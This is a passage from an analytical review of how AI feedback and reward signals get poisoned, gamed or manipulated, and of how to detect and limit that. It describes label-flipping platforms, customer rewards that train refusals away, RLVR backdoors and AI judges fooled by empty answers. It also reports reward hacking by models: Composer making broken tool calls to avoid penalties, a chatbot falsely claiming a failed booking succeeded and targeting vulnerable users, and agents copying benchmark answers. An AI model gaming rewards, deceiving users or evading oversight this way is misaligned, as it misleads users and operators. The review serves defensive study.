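Automated labelling can also get a user's meaning wrong. In Google's study, the language model used to classify users' tone often labelled pasted error messages as negative, although a programmer who pastes an error may only be asking for help. Nam and colleagues added a step that separated the programmer's own words from the pasted text. Even then, the labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the messages they checked by hand, and in 69% of those labelled positive. They used the labels for research, but suggest the same method could select conversations for training.

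Losing records also distorts the data if some kinds are more likely to be lost than others, as could have happened when Cursor discarded broken tool calls from Composer's training data.

A processing error can affect far more data than an attacker could control. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the public dataset from which Hillel and colleagues drew their clean examples. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release.

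Labels from paid annotators contain many mistakes too. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model disagreed with the human label on 25% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset, and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Reversing those labels before training models with DPO raised their win rate against a model without preference training from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. Reversing the labels therefore seems to have corrected more mistakes than it introduced, at least on HH-RLHF, though some of the original labels were probably right.

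Showing people their recorded choices may not catch the errors. Wu asked 50 paid participants to compare pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response the participant had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected in only 9% of these cases, and some praised details of the response they had rejected. The page showed neither the other response nor the original labels, so a better display might help, but an operator shouldn't count on raters to notice a swapped record.

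If AI judges replace the raters, they might still reward agreement, as some users do, when they can see the user's opinion. Wu asked language models which of two responses they preferred, then told them the other was much better and suggested they reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this test in its intended form, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

### Random errors and concentrated ones

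The damage from false labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer to another. With accurate records, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. If a fault reverses a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the recorded preference becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this is 0.62, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. The better answer still scores higher, but by only about a third as much. Suppose instead that the same number of errors all fall on one subject that makes up 30% of the data. If the model learns each subject separately, it gets the other 70% exactly right, but on this subject the gap is −1.39, so it prefers the worse answer. Real models share what they learn between subjects, so we need experiments to determine the outcome.

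Two experiments compared random errors with concentrated ones, both at a rate of 30%. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF and counted how often they reversed the preferences of a model trained on the original labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trained a simple policy with DPO on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts. They measured its KL divergence from the policy trained on the original labels, so a larger number means a greater change.

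| Experiment | Which 30% of labels were false | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, smaller reward model | Random | 20.4% of preferences reversed |
| Wu, smaller reward model | Pairs with a clear winner | 23% of preferences reversed |
| Wu, smaller reward model | Close pairs | 40% of preferences reversed |
| Yang and colleagues | Random | Divergence of 0.041 |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs whose responses differed most | Divergence of 0.155 |

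In Wu's experiment, errors on close pairs did about twice as much damage as random errors. They did nearly as much damage as reversing half of all labels at random, which reversed 44% of preferences. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, concentrated errors moved the policy almost four times as far as random ones.

The two results measure different things, although they seem to disagree about which errors are worst. Wu's close pairs had similar reward scores, while Yang and colleagues selected pairs whose responses had very different features. Two answers can be about equally good but have very different features. Wu also used language models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues used a linear formula on fixed features. Neither result gives a general rule for which labels an operator should protect first.

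Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this damage. With 10% of labels randomly reversed, the accuracy of Wu's smaller model fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model reversed 11.3% of its preferences. This could happen if about 6% of its preferences changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some preferences would probably change between any two training runs, so the corrupted labels may not account for all the reversals.

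Earlier work had been more reassuring about errors, mainly because it tested random ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found reward models fairly robust to randomly reversed labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, was 0.804 with 25% of its training labels randomised and 0.757 with 50%. The second score is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because randomising half the labels in two-way comparisons makes only about a quarter of them wrong, with the rest of the randomised labels correct by chance.

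Raters' honest mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people presumably make most of them when two responses are hard to tell apart. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) accounts for this with a training method that lets the chance of a false label depend on the pair of responses. If Wu's result holds more widely, errors on these hard comparisons also do the most harm. An operator that plans for random noise could then underestimate the damage from tired or careless raters.

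### Feedback that has gone out of date

A sincere, correctly recorded rating can still mislead training once the model has changed. Suppose users keep downvoting one version of a chatbot for rambling, and the next version is concise. If the operator trains on the old ratings again, those ratings will push the new version to be shorter still. The reward model learned that shorter is better from answers that were all too long, and has no examples of answers that were too short. Cursor avoids this problem with Tab by training only on reactions to the current model.

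Users' preferences also change over time. In its first post on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. Someone might enjoy compliments on the first day and find them tiresome after a month, but the thumbs-up from the first day remains in the data. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction addresses this, but the operator has to wait longer for feedback.

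### Routine chats that changed an agent's memory

An agent with stored memory can keep following an instruction in situations the user never had in mind. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations could make an agent's memory less safe. They used OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory and standing instructions in text files and can operate other software.

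The researchers used GPT-5.4 to write 70 conversations in English and Chinese about everyday work such as scheduling and messages. Each had 24 user messages and no planted attack. They also made four versions of each conversation with one planted instruction, which appeared, for example, as a note from a tool or a passage from a web page, bringing the total to 350. They ran each conversation three times on four models, resetting the memory every time.

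A rule-based Harm Score measured the changes to the agent's files. Each changed file gets a severity from 0 to 3 in each of three categories: weaker confirmation rules, broader use of tools, and acting with less supervision. The file's score is the average of the three severities multiplied by a weight from 1 to 3 for the file's importance, and the Harm Score is the sum of the file scores. In one conversation, a user preparing a meeting summary told the agent to carry out small actions without asking. The agent added rules to its main memory file, which has a weight of 3, telling it to act first and ask less often. The file had the maximum severity in all three categories, so it scored $3 \times (3+3+3)/3 = 9$.

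| Model | Average score, routine chats | Range of averages with one planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.03–4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.03–5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 5.73–7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 3.66–4.96 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that routine chats can be nearly as harmful as chats with a planted instruction. But each attacked chat also contains the whole routine chat, so the comparison shows only how much one planted instruction adds. It added little, and for every model, chats with at least one kind of planted instruction scored lower than the routine chats. The routine messages seem to have caused most of the change to memory.

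Those messages were less innocent than "routine" suggests, because Xu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 write messages that gradually reflected the change they were looking for. In the meeting example, the user repeatedly asked the agent to act without checking and told it to write down its new defaults. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also expanded 50 harmless conversations from public chat logs to 24 turns each. These led to lower scores than the fully synthetic chats, but still produced some risky edits with all four models.

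The study didn't test whether the agent later did anything unsafe. A rule such as "act first" could plausibly weaken the agent's security in future sessions, but the Harm Score only detects such rules in the files. Seven annotators reviewed 40 of the edits. The score caught 87% of the edits that most annotators considered risky, but it was also often high for edits they considered minor.

Xu and colleagues call the effect "unintended long-term state poisoning", but "corruption" is a better word because nobody tried to mislead the agent or its operator, and no model's weights changed. The memory is corrupted when the agent turns permission for a few small tasks into a default for other work. If the user wanted the agent to stop asking for permission, the stored rule is accurate, though perhaps unwise, and the memory isn't corrupted.

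An operator reading the final text in memory may not be able to tell which of these happened, or whether there was an attack. One of the instructions planted in the study was "execute first and confirm only when needed", which is close to what the user in the meeting example said openly. The operator would need to record where each rule came from to tell such cases apart.

Xu and colleagues also tested a defence, StateGuard, in which other language models review each change to memory and undo the risky ones. With three reviewers, each looking for one of the three problems it measures, the average Harm Score fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. This cost less than half a US cent per conversation, but the reviewers also undid 49% to 61% of harmless edits. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. Users may find a written rule easier to check than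 a swapped response, but Wu's participants rarely objected when the record of their own choice was wrong.

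## How reward models are manipulated after deployment

Besides feedback, the reward signal depends on the reward model or AI judge the operator chooses, the rules the operator writes to turn logs into scores, and the software that runs them, which often comes from a third party. A fault in any of these can make training favour responses the operator would not endorse, even if every rating is honest and every record is correct.

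The reward can be manipulated in three ways once a system is in use. An outsider can corrupt the data, weights or judge that it depends on. A customer or training platform can supply a harmful reward because the service lets them control it. The policy can also learn to get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward, without anyone intending it. Access controls may stop an outsider, but a customer already has permission to set the reward, and an operator can't cut off a policy's access to the reward that trains it.

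### Training platforms that swap labels

An outsider can corrupt a reward model by submitting poisoned ratings. Rando and Tramèr corrupted one with 212 swapped comparisons. A dishonest training platform can corrupt a reward model more easily because its customers hand over their whole dataset.

*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) tests an attack in which the training platform corrupts customers' preference data. The attacker either builds a platform or modifies open-source training software. When a customer submits preference data, a classifier picks out the comparisons on the attacker's chosen topic. The platform swaps the preferred and rejected responses in some or all of them, then trains the reward model and the policy as usual. Customers whose data doesn't touch on that topic get models trained without tampering.

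In the experiment, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech. About a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons contained hate speech. When the platform swapped all of these comparisons, accuracy on a general test set fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for a small reward model (DistilBERT) and from 66.7% to 63.4% for a GPT-2 reward model.

A customer might accept a loss of six or seven points in overall accuracy, but the model could have reversed almost all of its preferences on the topic that matters. For example, if a quarter of the test comparisons contained hate speech and DistilBERT reversed its preferences on exactly those, its accuracy on them would fall from 66% to 34%, but its overall accuracy would fall by only about 8 points.

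Entezami and Naseh then trained three GPT-2 models with PPO and scored their responses with a clean reward model. Models trained on tampered rewards generally scored lower, even when the platform had swapped only a quarter of the targeted labels. This supports the claim that a platform can defeat the customer's purpose, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is, because all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the clean reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time. The untampered models had also been trained on the clean reward model's scores, which gave them an advantage in the comparison.

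The tampered reward models also gave higher average scores to texts on the targeted topic. This proves little by itself, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Two reward models can rank every pair of texts the same way and still have different average scores.

### Customers who supply the reward

On some commercial services, the customer provides prompts and a reward function that scores responses, while the provider generates the responses and updates the model's weights. The function runs on the customer's side, so the provider receives only its scores.

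In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used Tinker, one of these services, to remove a model's refusals. They sent the model harmful requests and gave high rewards to harmful answers. They report that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates a group of responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. If response $i$ earns $r_i$, its advantage is

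$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Huang and colleagues used groups of 24. If 23 responses refuse and earn 0 while one complies and earns 1, the compliant response has an advantage of 4.8 and each refusal has one of −0.2. The model therefore has to comply only occasionally for training to pick up on it. If all 24 refuse, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

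The table gives average harmfulness scores for the open-weights model GPT-OSS-20B before and after this training. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, scored the answers, and higher scores mean more harmful answers.

| Safety benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.34 | 53.00 |
| AdvBench | 0.17 | 67.69 |
| HarmBench | 0.25 | 79.20 |

The training prompts came from BeaverTails, yet the scores rose more on the other two benchmarks, so the model had not just learned to answer particular requests. Its written reasoning also shifted from refusal to compliance, although the reward function scored only the final answers.

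This attack isn't feedback poisoning, because the customer doesn't mislead anyone about what people prefer. The provider's other customers should be unaffected, since Tinker trains a separate adapter. The attack would probably harm whoever the customer then uses the model against.

Huang and colleagues point out that a customer could also do this by accident. For example, a reward that counts only completed tasks would penalise every refusal. The provider can test for harmful reward functions, but it can't infer the customer's intentions from the result.

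### AI judges that reward empty answers

Many operators use a general language model as a judge instead of a trained reward model. An outsider can attack the judge through the text it reads. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such weaknesses, describes JudgeDeceiver, a method that automatically searches for wording that sways a judge's verdict. In a deployed system, the attacker would still have to get that wording in front of the judge, perhaps through an edited output or a web page quoted by the model being evaluated.

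A judge can also fail without an attacker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Given each question and a reference answer, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided whether the policy's response matched the answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model surged. It had learned to write only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

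Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, each only a stock phrase, a single punctuation mark or a space. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted these responses as correct on a set of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most successful empty response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
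| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

The last column matters more for training, because a policy needs only one response that works. Even a rate of 3% or 4% could cause trouble on hard questions. Honest attempts earn far more than empty answers when a model solves 40% of the questions of some type, but when it solves none, only empty answers earn a reward.

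These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Larger judges were often easier to fool, and taking a majority vote over several verdicts didn't help. Zhao and colleagues got the rates close to zero by retraining judges with 20,000 extra examples of answers cut off after the first sentence, all labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses appeared in those examples, so the fix generalised to some extent. A policy in training might still learn to exploit a different kind of weakness.

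### Do rewards checked by rules solve the problem?

For mathematics and programming, an operator can replace judges and preference data with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the final answer equals the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. Neither a user's thumbs-up nor flattery affects the score.

In an appendix, Sanderson and colleagues say they left GRPO out of their experiments on multi-stage poisoning because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", since no outside preference labels enter training. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, implanted backdoors in models trained with GRPO and verifiable rewards, without altering the program that checks the answers.

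Both papers can be right because they assume different attackers. Sanderson and colleagues' attacker swaps preference labels, which a rule-based reward doesn't use. Guo and colleagues' attacker adds prompts to the training set. Each prompt combines a harmful request with a problem that has a checkable answer, so that a model that refuses the request also leaves the problem unsolved. When a model complies and solves the problem, the checker correctly rewards the answer, but training also reinforces the harmful text that came with it.

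The attack needs prompts to which the model's responses vary, like the random-choice prompts in *LLM Hypnosis*. If a share $p$ of the responses in a group earn the reward, the average push towards rewarded responses is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half do and zero when all or none do. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that make compliance and refusal about equally likely, and kept the 200 on which a set of other models gave the most mixed results.

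Those 200 prompts made up about 2% of the training data. For the mathematics experiments, the table shows how often two models gave harmful answers to requests that contained the trigger.

| Model | Before training | After clean training | After poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% |

The poisoned models did about as well as the cleanly trained ones at mathematics and on safety tests without the trigger. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference, as Souly and colleagues also found in fine-tuning.

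The trigger is a long set of instructions that acts as a weak jailbreak even without poisoned training. On the JailbreakBench benchmark, the trigger raised the original Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 18%, and poisoned training raised that rate to 59%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that long triggers are easier to detect. Nobody would type one by accident, so this backdoor mainly suits an attacker who wants a private jailbreak.

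An ordinary user could hardly carry out the attack with a feedback button, because the operator needs a verified answer for every prompt and would normally take both prompts and answers from a prepared set of problems. The attacker is more likely to be a data supplier or someone who publishes a training set that others download.

The word "robust" should also describe the rule rather than GRPO, because GRPO trains a model to increase whatever reward it is given. Huang and colleagues, for example, used GRPO to train a model on a harmful reward. Sanderson and colleagues mention an exception themselves, in which many untrusted computers generate the responses and some of those computers poison the training.

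Rules can also reward the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that could read files during a benchmark and found saved results containing the expected answers. They copied the required text and scored 100% on all six test suites, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The scores were not used to update the agents' weights, but training on them would have reinforced the copying. With verifiable rewards, attackers have no preference labels to corrupt, but they can still tamper with the prompts, the reference answers and the computer on which the agent works.

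### Why raising a reward can lower quality

A policy can exploit a reward that nobody has tampered with, because every reward is an imperfect measure of quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises a classic result by Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that training against a learned reward model improved responses up to a point and then made them worse, as judged by a second, "gold" reward model.

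The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows how this can happen. Suppose a reference policy gives a weak answer 50% of the time, a good answer 49% of the time, and an answer that games the reward 1% of the time. The true quality of these answers is 0, 1 and 0, respectively, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 1.2.

| | Average reward | Average true quality | Share of gaming answers |
|---|---|---|---|
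| Before training | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Mild training ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 3% |
| Strong training ($\beta = 0.05$) | 1.11 | 0.47 | 53% |

Mild training mostly replaces weak answers with good ones. Once the weak answers are gone, further training can raise the reward only by replacing good answers with ones that game the reward model. An operator who sees only the reward would think the strongly trained model was the best of the three.

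In real training, nobody knows the true quality of an answer. To address this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a judge with a known flaw. It added 0.5 to the normal score of any answer with a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with one feature at a time.

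The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight cases. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to find. The delay ranged from 68 to 478 training steps. In the instruction-following task, the model exploited the favoured words first (step 116), then the format (301), then self-praise (478). This order matches how strongly each feature correlated with good answers early in training, so normal training may have made some features more common before the flaw did. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six cases.

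Exploiting the flaw reduced the model's real ability. On a health benchmark, it scored 42.8 at the start, 47.4 after training with the normal judge, and 36.1 after training with the judge that favoured self-praise. Models also praise themselves when nobody has planted this flaw. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the judge.

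### Composer's broken tool calls and clarifying questions

Published cases of reward manipulation in live products are rare. In one, Cursor's Composer learned from live users and exploited the reward twice. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL isn't a live case, because "production" there means training environments.

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer learned to deliberately make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it never received a negative reward.

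Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. A discarded example doesn't make the model more or less likely to repeat the output. Penalising failed attempts makes them less likely, which makes other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor designed Tab's reward to teach the model to stay silent when a suggestion would probably be rejected. Discarding broken calls unintentionally gave Composer a similar way to avoid a penalty, which Cursor fixed by counting those calls as negative examples.

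In the other incident, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward eventually discouraged further questions. Without a change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

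A single clarifying question usually looks reasonable, so reading individual conversations might not have revealed the problem. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either behaviour lasted or how many users encountered it.

### Meta's Love Reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply. Meta trained a reward model on 1 million examples to predict which replies would get one (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of replies get a heart, so Meta raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%.

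The predictions were good at first, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot between the average predicted score and the rate of hearts in live tests. None of those versions had trained directly on the predictions, so the correlation doesn't show that the predictions would stay reliable once a model learned to raise its score.

Meta then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

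| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is an increase from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and sometimes said goodbye on every turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

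The goodbyes were the most visible hack, but they can't explain much of the gain in hearts. Even if each extra goodbye attracted hearts at twice the usual rate, the 2.1-percentage-point increase in goodbyes would raise total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. Some users surely liked that tone, but helpfulness fell as hearts rose, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

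This reward model would also have been vulnerable to poisoning. It scored justified refusals too low because users rarely give them a heart. Meta tried filtering out the examples that caused this, but it helped little, and Meta decided to keep adversarial examples in the data and rely on the separate safety reward.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A model trained on user feedback could learn harmful behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

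In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.

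Realistically, not every user would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only some did. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else normal advice.

Targeting vulnerable users works because it avoids the bad ratings that the same behaviour would get from other people. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that sensible advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while encouragement gets one from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the rest. If the chatbot encourages everyone, its approval falls to 11.6%. If it encourages only the vulnerable users, its approval rises to 60.6%. A chatbot can therefore gain approval by targeting a tiny minority, with little visible change in the average.

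The result is like a backdoor triggered by signs of vulnerability, except that no attacker planted it. Those signs were unusually clear in the experiment because Williams and colleagues had another model write backgrounds implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users don't come with such descriptions, although a long conversation or a stored memory might reveal as much.

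The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence. Removing conversations that an AI judge rated harmful reduced the behaviour more, but sometimes the resulting model manipulated users more subtly.

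### Do real users expose reward hacks sooner?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because a model can exploit every step between the user's screen and the reward. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score.

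This has some merit, particularly for code. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a broken tool call has an obvious reason to be dissatisfied. Cursor receives most reactions within an hour and can deploy a corrected model a few hours later. A simulated user that never minded being asked questions would not have revealed the second problem.

But Cursor says monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and doesn't say who noticed the broken calls. Users' reactions to the broken calls could not have corrected the model through training, because Cursor was discarding those examples, so a complaint could have helped only if it reached a person.

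Users may also like the behavior that reward hacking produces. Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that said goodbye too often, and Han and colleagues found the problem by reading that version's replies. The GPT-4o update also did well with users before its release. In the booking experiment, the simulated users couldn't see the failure, so they couldn't object to it.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want. Their reply is most convincing when a failure is visible, causes the user trouble right away and leads to a reaction that the operator records. Failures in emotional support or in answers to factual questions often meet none of these conditions. Composer's tasks may also come to meet fewer of them, since Cursor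 expects future agents to work for hours before a user looks at the result.

### Signs of a manipulated reward

The clearest sign of manipulation is that the training reward rises while an independent measure falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by grading the same responses with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one from another family of models. If the training judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the policy must have changed in a way that only the training judge scores higher. A training judge that was merely generous would score responses higher by a constant amount, so the two sets of scores would rise and fall together.

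The second measure has to be independent, so it can't come from a judge that rewards the same patterns as the training judge. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model trained to praise itself on the instruction-following task scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the cleanly trained model. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. They suspect that the grader gave higher scores to the same patterns.

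Another sign is a change in how often the model does one thing, such as Composer's falling rate of edits. This change can appear before anything looks wrong in individual replies. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the version of Meta's chatbot with a weight of 0.1, although "bye" was already almost three times as common as in the baseline. But an operator has to be counting the right thing to notice, and few would have thought to track the word "bye" in advance.

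A backdoor can show up as a gap between the scores a clean reward model gives to answers to requests with and without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues compared these scores for harmful requests and found that the gap widened as the poisoned share of the preference data grew. This test requires the trigger, which an operator normally doesn't know.

| Manipulation | Independent measure falls | Rate of one behaviour drifts | Scores split on triggered inputs |
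|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's clarifying questions | Not reported | Yes, fewer edits | No trigger |
| Meta's training on hearts | Yes, helpfulness | Yes, more goodbyes | No trigger |
| Customer's harmful reward | Yes, on safety tests | Probably, fewer refusals | No trigger |
| Platform that swaps labels on one topic | Mainly in tests on that topic | Mainly on that topic | No trigger needed |
| Backdoor through verifiable rewards | Not without the trigger | Not without the trigger | Yes, if the operator knows the trigger |
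| Targeting 2% of users | Often not | Barely, in the overall average | Possibly, if the operator varies the user's background |

An operator who didn't know the trigger would see none of these signs of Guo and colleagues' backdoor, because the overall reward and the randomness of the model's output looked normal throughout training. Rewards on the 200 poisoned prompts did become more uniform as the model learned to comply, but the operator would have to know which prompts to examine.

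A platform that swaps labels could hide the swaps by evaluating the reward model on data with the same swaps. The reward and the supposedly independent evaluation score would then rise together. A customer could catch this with saved copies of some of the original comparisons, but not from the platform's report alone.

Narrow poisoning through ratings may be just as hard to detect, because it needs no trigger, does not change how the model usually behaves and barely affects general benchmarks. To detect it, an operator would have to ask the model about the subject the attacker chose.

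## How poisoned feedback can be detected and limited

An operator can counter poisoned feedback when accepting ratings, selecting training data, training the model, or testing and releasing it. Acting early helps because narrow poisoning may show none of the usual signs of a manipulated reward once the model has been trained on it.

A defence's test results depend on the attacker used. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Some of the best published results come from tests that did not include an adaptive attacker.

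### Limits on accounts

An operator can limit how much one account contributes. In the earlier example, 100 votes for a bad answer outweighed 20 for a good one, so the reward model gave the bad answer an 83% chance of being preferred. If the 100 votes came from 4 accounts and the 20 came from 20 people, counting each account once changes the totals to 4 and 20, and that chance falls to 4/24, or 17%. The reward gap changes from 1.61 to −1.61, so with $\beta = 0.5$, training divides the bad answer's odds by 25 instead of multiplying them by 25.

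If the 100 votes came from 100 accounts, the limit has no effect and the preference stays at 83%. The limit still means that one person needs 21 accounts to outvote the 20 honest users, rather than 21 ratings from one account. Asking new users for a phone number or payment card makes each account more expensive, but an attacker can buy existing accounts on the black markets that Bursztein describes. These checks should therefore deter a prankster better than a company that can pay for accounts.

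The limit on each account also has to apply to each subject separately. In a log of ten million ratings, an account limited to 0.001% of the total can still supply 100 ratings, and an attacker can use them all on one answer. A limit per subject requires software to group prompts by subject, and an attacker can try to phrase related prompts so that the software puts them in different groups.

Honest users who rate frequently also lose influence, which may be an improvement. In the earlier example of uneven rating habits, a tenth of users supplied 53% of the ratings. If every user receives 100 replies and the operator counts each rater once, their share falls to about 22%.

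An operator that uses paid raters can mix in comparisons with known answers. This catches careless work, but a rater who wants to promote one product can answer honestly on every comparison that doesn't involve that product.

### Records of origin

A useful record of a rating includes the account, the time, the model version and the server's own copy of the response. The server's copy stops users from rating text that the model never wrote, which matters because an attacker who can write the responses is far more effective than one who can only rate them. But an accurate record doesn't guarantee that the feedback is honest, since an attacker using a bought account also leaves an accurate record.

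Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, tested a check on origin in an agent with stored memory. Their system, Curator, gives each stored lesson a score:

$$\rho = \frac{V - \lambda H}{b}$$

Here $V$ is the lesson's estimated usefulness, $H$ its estimated harm, $b$ its size in bytes, and $\lambda$ the weight on harm. The agent keeps or accepts lessons with high scores. Usefulness alone can't exclude poisoned lessons, because the attacker writes them to look useful for the questions they want to influence. The harm estimate therefore includes a risk that depends on whether the lesson came from the agent itself, another agent or outside material, on its history across sessions, and on how much its text resembles an instruction.

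With four poisoned lessons in the memory of an agent running Qwen2.5-3B, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when the agent kept every lesson and never when it used Curator. Removing only Curator's origin-based risk check brought the success rate back to 75% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary tasks (60.4% against 60.5%). With fifteen poisoned lessons, the attack still failed against the full Curator, but its success rate was near 80% without the check.

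Wu and colleagues then let the attacker forge the origin, so that poisoned lessons appeared to come from the agent itself. The success rate rose to 30% with fifteen lessons. The check also considers whether a lesson is written as an instruction, so an attacker who forged the origin and wrote the lessons as plain facts might do better. For the same reason, the fall from 75% to zero isn't due to origin alone.

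Wu and colleagues call the zero "structural rather than statistical" because every poisoned lesson scored below the acceptance threshold, but this holds only for the attacks in that test. When they ran agents on physical devices that shared lessons over a wireless link, 2–3% of attacks succeeded with the check and 62–64% without it.

Curator doesn't change the model's weights, so the experiment doesn't show that an origin check would protect a model trained on ratings. A rating's origin is harder to forge because the operator's server records it, but it is less informative because every user's rating comes from outside.

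### Searching the ratings for poison

Anomaly detection looks for unusual ratings, such as a sudden burst on one subject or many on near-identical prompts. If a detector removes 90 of the attacker's 100 votes, 10 remain against 20 honest votes, and the preference for the bad answer falls to 33%. If it removes only 50, the attacker still wins with 71%. If each account also gets only one vote, an attacker facing a detector that catches 90% would need 200 accounts to match 20 honest people.

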